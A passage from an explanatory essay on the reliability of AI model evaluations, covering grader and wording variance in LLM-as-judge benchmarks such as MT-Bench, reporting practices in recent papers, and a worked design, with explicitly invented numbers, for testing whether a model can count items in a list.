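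Anand measures reliability as the share of the variance in average scores that comes from real differences between systems. A value of 1 means that a new sample of questions and graders would put the systems in the same order, and researchers conventionally ask for at least 0.8. With one grader and an unlimited number of questions, reliability approaches

limit = V_system / (V_system + V_system×grader)

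The system×grader component measures how much graders disagree about which systems are better. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, the system component was 0.044 and the limit was 0.60, which implies a system×grader component of about 0.029. A benchmark designer could not exceed that limit by writing thousands more questions while keeping one grader.

The figure depends on which graders are included. Three of the nine were there to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an older model, and a second copy of another grader, run through a different provider. With only the six current models, the limit for MT-Bench rose to 0.80 (interval 0.68 to 0.87), and the number of graders needed to reach a reliability of 0.8 with 30 questions fell from 25 to 5. The limits for the other three question sets were between 0.83 and 0.93, so a single good grader was enough for some purposes.

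Prompts can impose a similar limit. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studied programs that read a model's internal activity. It reports that their reliability in comparing four models would approach only 0.02 with unlimited items, but 0.54 with unlimited variations of the text around each item.

Changing the grading task can help more than adding graders. When Anand replaced a generic scoring guide with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers, the limit rose from 0.62 to 0.80 on the same material. Asking graders which of two answers was better raised it to 0.99. That estimate came from only 11 systems, but the lower end of its interval was still 0.93. In pairwise comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, which a tester can deal with by presenting every pair in both orders.

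Anand also collected 17 MT-Bench score improvements from published papers. The median was 0.17 points on a five-point scale, and all 17 were smaller than 0.54, the smallest difference that one grader could reliably detect with 80 questions. That threshold is probably too high for papers that used a good current grader and MT-Bench's own instructions, because it comes from the nine-grader panel and the generic scoring guide. The threshold also allows for disagreement between graders, which matters for claiming that one system is better than another but not for claiming that a particular grader prefers it.

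Graders can be highly reliable and still wrong, because graders that share a preference, such as for long answers, will agree with one another. On a set of article summaries that experts had also rated, going from 10 articles and one grader to 50 articles and nine graders raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71 and then stopped improving.

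To see whether readers could check such results, Anand searched for papers from 2024 to 2026 and found 628. Of the 312 sampled and successfully coded, 227 used an AI grader to compare systems. About 91% of these named the grader and 70% gave the number of questions, but only 16% controlled for the order of the answers and 20% said whether they had run the evaluation more than once. A language model did the coding. A person who checked 30 papers without seeing the model's answers got a similar figure, 17%, for the share that said whether they had repeated the evaluation. In the model's coding, 46% reported some measure of uncertainty. The review of 445 benchmarks found only 16%, but it covered different kinds of paper, so the difference doesn't show that practice has improved.

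### A worked design: "this model can count items in a list"

In the experiments by Ball and colleagues, GPT-4's accuracy on lists of 20 items ranged from 30% to 76% across four versions of the task. The following example shows how a tester could support a claim about counting in lists, using invented numbers that are realistic enough to show what the design would require.

1. Define the ability and the population. The ability is to report how many times a named entry occurs in a typed list. The population consists of English lists of 5 to 50 entries, made up of common nouns, personal names or product codes, with commas or line breaks between them. The named entry makes up 10% to 90% of the list. Longer lists, misspellings and other languages are outside the population, and the tester says so.
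2. Sample the lists. A program draws 600 lists at random, 200 from each of three ranges of length. It also calculates the right answers.
3. Sample the wordings. The tester asks 200 people how they would put such a question to a chatbot, has two others remove any request that means something different, and draws 20 of the rest at random. Some will put the question before the list and some after it.
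4. Fix the conditions and the scoring. The model gets no tools and no chain of thought, because allowing either would change the claim. Only the exact number counts as right, but "12", "twelve" and "There are 12" are all acceptable. Someone reads 200 answers to check that the scoring program handles them properly.
5. Run a small pilot to estimate the variance components, then decide whether to add lists or wordings.
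6. Test on unseen variants. The tester holds back some kinds of word, a new separator such as the semicolon, and ten more wordings, and uses them only after the main test.

Twenty wordings give a much more precise estimate of how much wording matters than three would. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) considers a similar design for the instructions given to AI graders and concludes that three phrasings give only an imprecise estimate. A standard calculation supports this. If the effects of wordings follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from half the estimate to six times the estimate with three wordings, and from about three quarters of the estimate to one and a half times with 20.

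A program can generate lists that no model has seen, so the lists don't have to be secret. Secrecy matters more for questions that experts write. In July 2026, NIST started a programme that tests models on datasets their developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Suppose that the model answers all 600 lists in all 20 wordings and gets 96% right. If accuracy varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points, the choice of wordings contributes 3/√20, or 0.67 points, to the standard error. Say that the choice of lists contributes 0.45 points and the remainder 0.15. The combined standard error is

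√(0.67² + 0.45² + 0.15²) = 0.82 points

With 20 wordings, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.09, so the margin is 1.7 points. The result would support the claim that, without tools or written reasoning, the model gives the exact count for about 96% of such lists (94% to 98%), averaged over the ways people like those 200 would ask. The tester should also report accuracy for each range of length, since accuracy on the longest lists could be much lower than 96%. A company that plans to use one fixed wording should test that wording, because accuracy with it could well be 90%.

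If accuracy on the unseen variants is also about 96%, the tester has some reason to extend the claim to other words and separators. If accuracy drops to 80% with semicolons, the tester has to exclude semicolons from the claim.

If a model gets every list right, the test would need harder lists. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proposes generating items that a model passes about half the time and using nine reference models to place them on a common scale of difficulty. For counting, the tester could lengthen the lists until the model usually fails, as Dai and Fan did with rows of identical symbols, and report a length limit instead of a success rate.

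### What wider claims cost

The full design needs 12,000 answers, but a design with a twentieth as many would lose little precision. The tester could ask about each of the 600 lists only once, using each wording for 30 lists. With the same invented components, the standard error would rise from 0.82 points to 1.05. But the tester would learn less about which lists are hard and whether that depends on the wording.

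Graders add to the cost. Messing estimated that using three wordings and three graders instead of one of each on the safety benchmark AILuminate would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three graders and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the error by only a further 5%. In law or medicine, the larger expense is likely to be paying experts to write the questions and confirm that a new wording doesn't change the answer.

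The claim that a model can count in general also requires a sample of tasks, such as counting the commas in a paragraph or the late payments in a table. If accuracy varied between such tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, a test of ten tasks would have a margin of error of about 7 points, however many items each task had. Real tasks may vary more than that. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) treated four safety benchmarks as a sample of possible ones and estimated the reliability of the models' overall scores at 0.25. The estimate was low mainly because the models' relative positions changed from one benchmark to another. Its interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so the study had too few models and benchmarks to show whether overall safety scores are reliable.

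### No list of wordings or tasks is complete

The 200 people in the worked design will not think of every way to ask for a count, and someone will always be able to name a task the tester left out. The theory doesn't solve this problem, because it starts from a population that has already been defined. Brennan says the investigator decides which conditions to admit, and that others must judge whether the choice suits their purposes. Messing likewise concedes that a precise estimate can come from items that miss part of the ability.

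The choice of population can also determine the result. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, differences in wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. That figure excludes a fifth wording, which did not tell the models to answer with a letter and led to many cut-off replies. Including it and counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. Leaving that wording out is reasonable because it changed the required form of the answer, but some users would write such a prompt.

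So no sample can establish the unqualified claim that a model can count. The objection is much weaker against a claim that names its population. A critic who thinks French lists matter can test some, and a poor result would show that the claim doesn't extend to them, without making it false for English lists. The tester has to define the population before seeing any results. Otherwise, the tester could raise the score by dropping the hardest wordings afterwards, which is much like publishing only the successes.
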